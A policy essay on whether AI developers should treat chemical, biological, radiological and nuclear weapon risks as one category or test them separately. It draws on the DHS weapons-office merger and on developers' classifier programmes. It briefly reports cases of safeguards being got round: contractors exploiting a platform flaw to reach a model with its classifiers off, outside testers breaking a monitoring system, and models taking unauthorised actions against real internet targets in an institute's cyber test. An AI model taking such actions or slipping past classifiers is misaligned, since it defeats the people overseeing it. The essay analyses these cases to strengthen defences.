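The last advantage of a single category is that nobody can drop a weapon type without explanation. Anthropic removed the nuclear and radiological thresholds from its policy without giving a reason, but OpenAI must still write something about each of the four types because the laws name them all. This protection is limited, because a company can name a weapon in its framework and hardly test for it. Both companies still include chemical weapons in their categories, yet Anthropic ran no chemistry tests on Claude Opus 5.

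### When biology stands in for chemistry

OpenAI uses biological tests as its indicator of chemical risk, which is the clearest case of a shared category replacing a separate test. In 2026, some people who work on AI evaluations began to argue that chemistry needs its own tests, because biological tests can miss abilities that matter mainly in chemistry, such as planning a synthesis, improving a process, and scaling up production from the laboratory. They accept that the two fields share laboratory methods and that "chem-bio" is a sensible grouping for tools and infrastructure.

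Chemicals don't multiply after release, so a chemical attacker has to produce the full amount needed. A model that became much better at solving production problems could therefore add to chemical risk without scoring any higher on a virology test.

Biology and chemistry also call for different kinds of test questions. Evaluators can organise many biological tests around a particular pathogen or toxin. In chemistry, the danger depends on the substance, how someone makes it, the quantity and the intended use, and changing one of these can turn a medicine or an industrial product into a weapon. A test that asks about 500 dangerous chemicals mostly measures a model's recall, and is weak evidence of whether the model can help with a project or with an unlisted compound.

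A team of mostly biologists is more likely to write the list. They know which pathogens to ask about and may take the same approach to chemistry without noticing what it leaves out. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it is plausible when biologists outnumber chemists as heavily as they did in Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview.

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article on AI and chemical weapons, lists several separate chemical tests, including ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 prompts. According to the article, they all check whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it, or refuses to discuss it, but none checks whether a model could help an analyst find a secret weapons programme in trade records and satellite images. The article proposes such a test for defenders, but with only moderate confidence that this is the right remedy, because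 there are few confirmed cases to build it from.

According to the same article, the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, acknowledged the problem with biological proxies in a March 2026 report. But the criticism the article quotes, that the proxy leaves chemical risks undertested, comes from a commentary that its source list dates to November 2025, four months before the OPCW's report. The criticism may well be right, but it doesn't have the OPCW's authority.

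One objection to separate testing is that chemical attacks do far less harm than a pandemic could, so a team with limited time should test for pandemic risk. Supporters of separate testing don't claim that the worst cases are equal, but they want to understand chemical abilities independently. They point out that some compounds that are manageable in a laboratory could have very different consequences if someone produced or released them on a larger scale.

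The reply is a good argument for testing, but not for equal funding. The expected toll from chemical attacks is still far below most estimates for biological ones, but a few more expert reviews would cost little and could change the chemical estimate substantially. Some people worry more about AI-assisted poisoning of chosen individuals than about mass attacks. That concern is reasonable, but such poisonings would fall below every threshold for catastrophic harm, so preventing them belongs with a developer's ordinary work against violent crime.

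### Whether the two scores rise together

A biological proxy would be harmless if chemical and biological ability always rose together, but published results don't settle whether they do. Anthropic's chemists and biologists reached similar findings on Mythos Preview, but their ratings of Mythos 5.1 differed, and the chemists disagreed among themselves. In Amazon's trial, only the radiological result exceeded the threshold, which at least shows that one model can exceed a threshold in one field and stay within it in others.

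*Mind the Chemical Gap* warns that AI models' chemical capabilities could increase unnoticed if warning thresholds are set for biology. Its charts use the author's own estimates instead of measured scores, so they illustrate this concern but don't test it.

Even if biology and chemistry scores were closely correlated, a biology test would miss some models that exceed the chemistry threshold. In a hypothetical population of models, scores in the two fields follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. Both thresholds are one standard deviation above the average, and one model scores 0.8 standard deviations above average in biology, just below the threshold. Its expected chemistry score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. About 26% of models with this biology score would therefore exceed the chemistry threshold, and the biology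 test would miss them.

The level of each threshold matters even more. If a chemical weapon takes less skill to make, so that the right chemical threshold is only half a standard deviation above average, the same model would exceed it about 69% of the time. A developer therefore has to show that the biological alarm sounds early enough for chemistry, and a correlation alone can't show that.

Evaluators could check this fairly cheaply by giving the same models matched tests in both fields and examining the models whose scores differ. *Mind the Chemical Gap* reports that the research organisation RAND ran 27 models through eight knowledge benchmarks in 2025 to study biology. An exercise of similar size with matched chemistry questions would be enough to start with, especially if it included models that developers had trained heavily on chemical data. Knowledge tests would still miss some practical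 skills, so similar scores would support using one field as a proxy for the other without fully justifying it.

### What a joint result conceals

Combining results across weapon types can also hide a high score in one of them. Suppose a company scores a model's uplift at 5 for biological, 4 for chemical, 14 for radiological and 3 for nuclear weapons, with an alarm threshold of 10. The average is 6.5, which is below the threshold even though the radiological score is above it. Amazon could repair its model because it had kept the four results separate.

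A stricter rule would trigger a warning when any one type exceeded 10. That protects against averaging, but if a developer announces only that a model has "reached the CBRN threshold", a DNA supplier, a chemical distributor and a hospital with a radioactive source won't know which of them should be more careful. Some will take unnecessary precautions, and after a few such announcements all of them may start to ignore the warnings. Anthropic's old CBRN-3 threshold, which covered all four weapon types, had this weakness.

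A joint threshold also tends to bring a single standard of protection, which can't suit every weapon. Panofsky (1998), in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, notes that wartime British air defences shot down about one in ten attacking German aircraft. Over ten raids, that cut the attacking force by a factor of three, and London survived. The same success rate would have been useless against nuclear bombers, since one large warhead could have destroyed most of the city. Likewise, an AI safeguard that stops nine attackers in ten would be very good against chemical attacks but frighteningly inadequate against an engineered pandemic. If a company sets one standard for both, it will probably be too weak for the pandemic or needlessly strict for everything else.

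Treating CBRN as one category leads people to apply evidence about one type of weapon to the others. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI when novices tried laboratory tasks in biology. Anyone who cites this as evidence that "AI adds little to CBRN risk" is also making a claim about chemists, bomb-makers and state nuclear programmes, which the study did not test. People also generalise from alarming evidence. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took test tubes to a White House office building to show officials how a chatbot had helped him plan a pandemic. Even Hersman and Nelson, who object to the focus on pandemics, open an article about all kinds of weapons of mass destruction with his demonstration.

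### Harmless work that broad safeguards block

A category that covers chemistry and nuclear science includes far more ordinary work than one that covers only dangerous pathogens. The more harmless requests a classifier screens, the more it will wrongly block. The next table uses invented figures for a classifier that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

| Requests screened | Malicious requests among them | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per catch |
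|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million about pathogens | 10 | 9 | 5,000 | About 560 |
| 10 million about chemistry and nuclear engineering | 10 | 9 | 50,000 | About 5,600 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second it blocks ten times as many requests for each success. The people affected would include chemists improving a medicine, reactor engineers and hospital physicists. If stopping a biological attack also prevents more deaths, the case for accepting false alarms is even stronger in the first row.

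Chemistry is particularly hard to screen because drug companies, accident investigators and poisoners can all use the same knowledge. A rule triggered by the name of a common industrial chemical will inconvenience many more people than one triggered by the name of a pathogen, which will mostly affect a fairly small group of specialists. A chemical classifier therefore needs to account for quantity, purpose and the rest of the conversation. Companies can use the same software for every field and still set it differently for each, so the inconvenience caused by broad refusals is an argument against uniform settings and only a weak one against a shared category.

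### The older dispute over "weapons of mass destruction"

Diplomats and arms control specialists have argued for decades about a similar grouping, "weapons of mass destruction". According to *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011), a United Nations commission first defined the term in 1948 to cover atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". The commission dealt with conventional arms and wanted to specify which weapons were outside its scope. The grouping therefore began as an administrative convenience, like OpenAI's first CBRN category.

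The meaning of "weapons of mass destruction" then changed. Until about 1991, Enemark writes, people who used the term almost always meant nuclear weapons. By 2006 a survey had found more than 40 definitions, some of which included explosives or cyberattacks. The definition in American criminal law was even broader, and prosecutors used it to bring charges over pipe bombs.

Panofsky, a physicist, thought the grouping made each kind of weapon harder to control. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, while five states may lawfully keep nuclear weapons, which he considered by far the most destructive. The United States had given up chemical and biological weapons, so it could threaten to answer a chemical or biological attack only with conventional force or nuclear weapons. Grouping nerve gas with hydrogen bombs makes a nuclear threat look more proportionate than it is. Panofsky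 feared that such threats against states with chemical or biological weapons would undermine efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading, because other states might want nuclear weapons as a deterrent too.

He also found that the order of concern depended on the attacker. For states at war, he put nuclear weapons far ahead of the others and thought chemical weapons relatively ineffective. For terrorists he reversed the order, because a nuclear device would be extremely difficult to build in secret without a state's help. An AI policy that sets one threshold for both lone individuals and governments doesn't account for this difference.

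Enemark argues that the CBRN label obscures the nuclear danger, exaggerates the chemical one and misrepresents biological weapons, which range from nearly harmless to catastrophic. His evidence on chemical weapons is strong for past wars. Only 2% to 3% of soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, and gas caused less than 1% of battle deaths. His argument about biological weapons is less convincing as a guide to the present. He infers from a short record of small attacks that a biological attack as bad as a nuclear explosion is highly unlikely, but hardly any of those attacks used contagious agents, and he wrote before AI models could help anyone with virology.

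He is right, however, that the label misleads readers. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. A small chlorine attack would have made that forecast true, but many readers must have pictured a nuclear explosion. A forecast about AI-enabled "CBRN attacks" would mislead readers in the same way.

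The Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise objected that the term "WMD" combined weapons that differ greatly in their effects, in how hard they are to acquire and in the defences available against them. The 2003 invasion of Iraq had made this a political matter. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* sets out critics' argument that the term equated Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons with far more dangerous nuclear ones, and so increased public fear. Many other things contributed to the war, so nobody can say how much the term mattered.

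The comparison with AI policy has limits because the term "weapons of mass destruction" implies severity, while "CBRN" only lists four types of weapon, so its parts are easier to separate. The older dispute is good evidence that weapons grouped for convenience can come to look equally dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about whether a company with a CBRN team would test its models badly.

### The US office that merged the four

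In December 2017, the Department of Homeland Security combined its Domestic Nuclear Detection Office with most of its Office of Health Affairs, which handled biological and chemical threats, to form the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Congress had earlier barred the department from spending money on such a merger without congressional approval, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress wrote the new office into law in 2018.

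The merger made the division of money harder to see. The department requested about $330 million for the nuclear office and $111 million for the health office for their last year as separate offices. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) gives a single appropriation of about $402 million for the merged office in 2021.

GAO's auditors found several problems, but the merger explains some of them much better than others.

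| What GAO found | How well the merger explains it |
|---|---|
| The new office stopped assessing gaps in nuclear and radiological detection, which other agencies had valued | Well: the old nuclear office did this work |
| Staff engagement scored 37.6 in 2019, against 57.1 for the next-lowest part of the department | Partly: a clash of cultures contributed, but morale was low across the department |
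| Completion of a programme to replace radiation monitors at ports slipped from 2020 to 2024 | Poorly: officials also cited technical faults, a contract dispute and a government shutdown |
| The office didn't continue a chemical defence pilot in five places | Poorly: the pilot projects had ended in 2015, before the merger |

The loss of the assessment is the finding most relevant to AI policy. The office stopped studying what the country couldn't detect, although no one had decided that nuclear smuggling no longer mattered and other nuclear work, including threat assessments, continued. The acting head later admitted that the office had lost its focus on nuclear and radiological risk and promised to restore it, according to Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture*. An AI developer that merged its teams could similarly keep running familiar tests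 without checking what they missed.

A broad remit can also make an instrument worse at the common cases, because it has to cover everything. The port monitors illustrate this danger, though the merger didn't create it. The border officers who would use the new machines complained that the specifications covered threats they thought improbable, and believed this had contributed to both the delay and the number of false alarms. The merged office denied that the requirements had caused the delay and said that their technical basis dated from 2015. GAO reported the dispute without settling it.

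The merger also brought gains. The merged office led the department's first moves towards a joint chemical strategy, which was issued in 2019. Before that, several parts of the department had run chemical programmes for years without fully coordinating them. The office also expanded a programme for detecting nuclear materials in cities from five areas to 13. State and local officials told GAO they were generally satisfied with the programme's training and equipment but wanted better communication.

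By 2025 the office was combining some of its work and separating the rest. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists separate programmes for airborne biological agents, for nuclear and radiological materials, and for chemical incidents. Mobile teams carried detection equipment for all four types of threat, and a training division served first responders of every kind. This division seems sensible, because a mobile team can use the same vehicle and police contacts for every threat, but a biological sensor can't detect uranium. The list counts activities but doesn't show how well they worked.

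Because the nuclear, biological and chemical programmes shared an office, a problem with one statute also unsettled all of them at once. The office's legal authority expired in December 2023, and about two dozen employees, roughly 10% of its staff, left over the following six months, according to Federal News Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back amid low morale*.

The office has since closed. The department's 2026 spending law dismantled it and moved its functions elsewhere in the department, according to Legis1, which cites a Congressional Research Service study. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reports that the training staff went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency and that a civil service coordinator will replace the assistant secretary who ran the office. An official budget file from July 2026 still lists the office by name, but this is an accounting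 entry and doesn't show that the office still operates.

Coyle approves of moving the port monitors to the border agency that uses them, but he expects the work as a whole to lose influence because a coordinator has less standing than an assistant secretary. Splitting the office may therefore match experts to tasks better but remove the senior official who could demand money for all the work. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

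### One legal category with separate tests

A law can keep a single CBRN duty but require a separate threat model for each of the four weapon types, describing who might attack, what stops them now and where AI could help them. The developer would then test its AI system against a separate threshold for each type and publish four results. The four types could still share classifier software, account monitoring and a reporting line.

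This arrangement keeps most of the benefits of a single category. The document must still cover every weapon type, and one monitoring system still covers an attacker who moves between weapons. The arrangement also addresses proxies and joint thresholds. A developer could still use a biological test as an early warning for chemistry, but it would have to present the test as a proxy and give evidence that biological and chemical abilities rise together. OpenAI's legal framework would have to describe serious radiological help, which none of its three tiers does now.

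Separate thresholds are feasible, at least for simple tests. *Mind the Chemical Gap* cites a 2025 technical report that set a threshold for hazardous chemical knowledge based on experts' score of 43.3% on a standard set of questions. A knowledge test measures danger only crudely, but a developer can use one to set a separate threshold for chemistry without waiting for a perfect evaluation.

Four tests produce more false alarms than one. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly exceeding its threshold, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A developer can reduce the resulting disruption by repeating a test before acting on it, and by strengthening safeguards only for the type of risk that test measures, so that a radiological alarm, for example, brings no new restrictions on virologists.

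Some details should be withheld from publication, because a detailed nuclear result could reveal secrets and a list of weak spots could help attackers choose a weapon. A government institute could hold the details while the developer published the broad finding, who had checked it and when. Where nobody has run a test, the published entry should be "not tested", since readers could take a blank space, or a low score borrowed from another field, as reassurance.

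The cost depends on how much work the law requires for each type. Four trials on the scale of Hong and colleagues' would waste money and scarce experts' time. A short threat model and a small expert review for each type would be much cheaper, and the developer could reserve expensive trials for cases where the result might change a decision. Separate results don't require equal effort, so a developer could reasonably publish ten pages on pandemics and one on dirty bombs.

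The greater risk is that the four entries become a formality. A company could copy last year's radiological paragraph into each new document, much as the Homeland Security office kept its nuclear programmes running after it had stopped looking for gaps. To prevent this, each weapon type needs a named expert who must sign off on the result and can refuse to. One person could sign for both radiological and nuclear weapons, but a virologist shouldn't sign for chemical weapons.

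## What developers, safety institutes and funders should each take on

An AI developer, a government safety institute and a funder should spend their next million dollars differently, even if they all agree that an engineered pandemic is the worst risk. A developer can change its model and see what people ask it, an institute can test rival companies' models and employ staff with security clearances, and a funder can pay for defences outside AI. If all three hired virologists to question the same chatbot, they would mostly repeat one another's work.

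Developers, safety institutes and funders face the same risks, but the tractability term in the budget formula differs for each. A developer might think dirty bombs are important and still do nothing about hospital radiation sources, because it has no way to secure them.

### Developers: reliability before new domains

A developer's main advantage is that it can watch misuse as it happens. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a Scripps News article, quotes the company's claim that AI providers gain "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". A new specialist could use that access to strengthen biological safeguards or to extend safeguards to another weapon type. But a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 suggests that developers should prioritize checking that their existing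 safeguards are switched on.

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes the details from the company's August risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic's policy covers. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

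A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer could notice. Two bloggers who read the risk report, ai.rud.is and thezvi, give the same figures for the scale of the problem.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and safety testing had produced another 378, which left 62. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it thinks serious help with a weapon would take weeks. Thezvi is less sure of that reasoning, because an attacker stuck on one problem may need only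 one good answer.

The review is fairly reassuring about those contractors, if Sonnet 5 flagged the worst transcripts. It is less reassuring about Anthropic's other systems. According to The Next Web, the company now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and has raised its February rating of the risk from very low to low. The February report did not consider the contractor platforms. A few contractors also exploited a flaw on those platforms to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, though it then contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

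Closing a route that bypasses a classifier can prevent more misuse than improving the classifier. Suppose a company's classifier stops 90% of the malicious biological requests that reach it, and the company can either halve the 10% it misses or close the route. Closing the route prevents more misuse if more than about 5% of malicious users would find it.

Closing a gap in an existing safeguard can also be better than covering a new weapon type. In the first invented budget above, AI added 1,000 expected deaths a year through biology and 0.25 through radiological weapons. If one malicious biological user in 1,000 found the bypass, it would cause more deaths than a perfect radiological safeguard could prevent. With the lower death toll for a biological attack, about 3% of those users would have to find it for the same to be true. And if a company added a radiological classifier to a system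 like Anthropic's, the same faulty setting might well turn off that classifier too.

Developers can look for such gaps with little effort. They can send harmless test messages that should trigger a classifier through every route people use to reach a model, then check that the system blocks and records each one. This test would probably have exposed the problem on the contractor platforms within days in May 2025. Outsiders can also help. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

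Once the classifiers run everywhere, deeper biological work becomes the better investment, especially against skilled groups. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a well-resourced group develops and uses a new weapon much worse than COVID-19 at no more than about 1 in 50 per decade, and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Thezvi thinks 1 in 50 is too low. If such a weapon killed 10 million people, expected deaths would be between 50 and 20,000 a year across that range. Even 50 is more than the roughly 31 deaths a year recorded from chemical terrorism, although AI would account for only part of those expected deaths.

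But a better classifier won't stop a state that steals the model's weights and runs the model without it. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. It says no leading developer can stop those yet. According to ai.rud.is, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as companies close the easier routes to an unprotected model. A developer worried mainly about state programmes should therefore secure the weights before doing further work on biological classifiers. Securing them would reduce the risk from all four weapon types.

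Covering more types of weapon doesn't always require a new team. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a weapons project can consist of requests that each look innocent. Reviewing a month of activity could expose a chemical or nuclear project as easily as a biological one, provided that the reviewers can consult someone who understands the subject. Keeping the data reduces privacy, particularly for customers who chose Anthropic because it kept none of theirs.

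### Turning nuclear secrets into a classifier

A company can monitor for nuclear misuse without learning nuclear secrets, as Anthropic did by building a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list's security classification low enough to share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier.

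The two sides also had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier, and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The company reported 96% accuracy when it announced the classifier in August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) repeated that figure. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful ones and raising no false alarms. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful.

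Hardly any real conversations are harmful. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a classifier that called all of them harmless would be 99.99% accurate. The false alarm rate therefore matters much more than overall accuracy, and the test measured it poorly. If the test had 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that got all 80 right could still have a true false alarm rate of nearly 4%. With one harmful conversation in 10,000, even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every harmful conversation caught.

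The 96% result is also weak evidence that people who disguise their purpose would be caught, because Anthropic describes its test prompts as clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The test prompts and the list of warning signs both came from NNSA expertise, so they may have the same gaps. The test did not measure how much Claude's answers would have helped anyone.

Anthropic has reported some results from running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a later step that summarised the flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. It also flagged conversations by Anthropic's own safety testers, who didn't know it was running. That is good evidence that the classifier could spot deliberately alarming questions in real use, but Anthropic did not report catching a real attacker.

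Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She is right about secrets the model doesn't have, but a more capable model might work out some of them from published physics. The classifier can also identify a person who is trying to build a weapon, even when the model's answers are useless.

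A stronger reason for modest expectations is that attackers mainly lack material, not designs. Developers should therefore use their next nuclear project to look for attempts to deceive suppliers or evade export controls. Other companies could start by copying the existing classifier, since Anthropic has offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. That should require much less than a year of NNSA staff time.

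### Institutes: secret tests, chemistry and shared specialists

Government institutes can compare companies in a way that no company can. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on models from several developers. According to ai.rud.is, ten runs led to 19 unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its cyber classifiers turned off. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its risk report. Thezvi concludes from that report that the institute is much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new ways round the company's safeguards.

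Outside reviewers can also correct a company's reasoning. METR (2026), which Anthropic lists as an outside tester, reviewed the part of the February risk report on automated AI research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". One miscounted answer could also matter in the company's evidence on chemical uplift, which is also a small set of expert opinions.

Secret tests are worth an institute's time if they produce something that people without clearance can use. The NNSA's list of warning signs changed a safeguard because the agency wrote it for a company to use. A classified report that only a few officials may read won't do that. An institute could ask its country's nuclear laboratories for similar lists on purchasing and smuggling, and could publish whether each new model helps more than the last. It shouldn't build its own team of weapon designers, who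 are scarce and already work at those laboratories.

Chemistry is better suited to an institute's own testing because much of the work doesn't require secret information. Amazon has already run a planning trial with novices, and an institute could run a similar one comparing chemistry graduates with and without AI, using current models from several companies. If AI raised the average score by one standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' scores vary, a trial with 17 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 64 people in each group. Either trial would provide far more information than the conflicting judgments of three experts.

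An institute can also share specialists among companies. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs two weeks of radiological and nuclear review. That is 40 weeks of work, roughly one full-time job. If each company hired its own specialist, each specialist would have only eight weeks of this work a year. Two part-time reviewers at an institute would be better than one full-time reviewer, because they could check each other's work and cope when two companies release models in the same month. The companies would have to trust the institute with unreleased models, and a mistake by the shared reviewers would affect all five.

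### Funders: what nobody else will pay for

A funder should ask whether a project would happen without its money. If there is an 80% chance that an AI company would pay for a biological evaluation anyway, a grant for it achieves on average only a fifth of what it appears to. DNA screening and the security of radioactive sources are better candidates, because both are weak controls outside the model and AI companies have little reason to pay for them. The Federation of American Scientists also wants investment in public health plans and other preparation for attacks, but warns that preparation shouldn't excuse a failure to prevent them.

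Grants would also be well spent on neglected expertise. A fellowship could teach chemists how to evaluate AI models, or support nuclear policy researchers who lost their funding when the MacArthur Foundation left the field. Funders can't give security clearances, so they should pay for nuclear work that doesn't need one, such as studying how AI could help someone deceive an exporter.

Companies will rarely pay for research that could embarrass them, such as independent repeats of their tests, comparisons between their safeguards, and studies of whether those safeguards matter once capable open-weight models exist. The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published a comparable account of failures in its own safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, can demand an outside review of the risk reports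 but has not done so. A funder could pay reviewers directly so that they don't depend on the company for their fees.

### The Asilomar Principles and a shared forum

Some decisions need all three kinds of organisation. In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, national laboratories and universities to Asilomar, in California. The organisers then adopted seven principles for AI in nuclear and biological security, which Berke and colleagues published in June. In brief:

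- AI must protect human survival and never weaken the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
- People must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and reduce the danger of escalation.
- AI developers must help to anticipate risks, for example by assessing new capabilities before release.
- AI tools that monitor or verify peaceful activities must meet established standards of evidence and human accountability, and must not help anyone evade detection.
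- Governance must include all countries, and restrictions should go with efforts to reduce the incentives for acquiring weapons.
- AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The principles set no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. Only the conference's secretariat adopted them, so they don't bind the companies or governments whose staff attended. Their most useful consequence may be the accompanying proposal by Herzog and colleagues for a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Herzog and colleagues want this forum because companies have often stopped short of restricting profitable models.

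Members of such a forum could divide up work they would otherwise duplicate. A developer might report a new model ability, an institute might test for it in other companies' models, and a funder might pay to repair the control that the ability threatens. But companies could use the forum to look responsible while they delay action. It should therefore start with a specific task, such as producing a shareable list of warning signs of nuclear purchasing fraud within a year.

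The principles leave out chemical weapons and touch on radiological risk mainly through sabotage and theft at nuclear facilities. A forum with the same scope would reproduce the gap in current testing. Including a few chemists and someone from the OPCW would avoid this and take little effort.

### Three defensible portfolios

The next table divides ten units of new effort, in posts or grants, for each kind of organisation. The numbers are judgements and do not cover existing teams.

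| | Pandemics first | Test the gaps | State programmes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 biology, 4 reliability and shared monitoring, 1 chemistry | 3 biology, 4 reliability and shared monitoring, 2 chemistry, 1 radiological and nuclear | 2 biology, 2 reliability and shared monitoring, 4 weight security, 2 nuclear purchasing |
| Institute | 7 biology, 2 chemistry, 1 radiological and nuclear | 3 biology, 4 chemistry, 3 radiological and nuclear | 4 biology, 1 chemistry, 5 nuclear |
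| Funder | 8 DNA screening and outbreak defences, 1 chemistry, 1 radioactive sources | 4 DNA screening and outbreak defences, 4 independent chemical and radiological tests, 2 radioactive sources | 4 DNA screening and outbreak defences, 4 export controls and nuclear policy, 2 training |

"Pandemics first" assumes that a contagious attack could kill millions and that AI adds at least slightly to its likelihood. It allows that AI could also help chemical attackers, but assumes that even a large increase in chemical attacks would kill fewer people. The developer has no nuclear post of its own and relies on the institute's shared reviewer.

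"Test the gaps" assumes that the low estimates for chemical and radiological uplift could easily be wrong, and that a few inexpensive tests would show whether they are. The plan is temporary, and if the tests find little after about two years, the posts should go back to biology.

"State programmes first" assumes that AI helps trained teams much more than novices, and that governments are the most likely users of the worst weapons. Chemical risk gets little effort under this plan because many states could already make the older chemical weapons. The plan is weaker if states can train their own capable models, since safeguards at Western companies would not affect those models.

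Developers, institutes and funders can choose different plans. On present evidence, "Pandemics first" suits most developers and funders, while institutes should test the gaps, because everyone else can use their results. An organisation that works closely with a national laboratory has a better case for putting states first, since it may have information that justifies the choice.

### Events that should shift effort

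Any of these plans could be wrong, so each organisation should write down in advance what would change it.

| Event | What should change |
|---|---|
| An independent trial finds that AI clearly improves chemical plans | Institutes repeat it with other participants; developers move posts from biology and set a separate chemical threshold |
| A second company's model exceeds a radiological threshold | Developers add radiological safeguards; funders spend more on securing radioactive sources |
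| Investigators confirm that someone used AI to evade nuclear export controls | Developers search their traffic for similar requests; institutes test other models; funders help suppliers to verify orders |
| A novice laboratory trial with current models finds a large effect | All three move effort to biology, and funders put DNA screening first |
| An open-weight model matches the leading models in biology | Funders and governments put more into outside defences, because safeguards on closed models will stop fewer people |
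| A developer finds another long gap in its safeguards | The developer delays work on new weapon types until it has checked every route to its models |

Planners should usually move a few posts in response to a single result, rather than a whole budget. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that AI helps substantially with chemical weapons, and that a trial would come out positive 80% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. One positive trial raises the planner's estimate from 20% to 67%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. A negative first trial lowers it to about 5%, which would justify ending the extra chemical work.

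Someone other than the developer should judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report found that its models may provide significant uplift to the attackers covered by its novel-weapons threshold, but that they don't meet the threshold as Anthropic reworded it in May 2026. The same finding would have been much harder to dismiss under the earlier wording, which required only significant help. Thezvi expects that if a leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stayed below a threshold.

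Some of the evidence may arrive too late to change course. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether it will come in time and whether anyone can speed it up. A company can run a chemical trial within months, but a government might keep a nuclear smuggling case secret for years.
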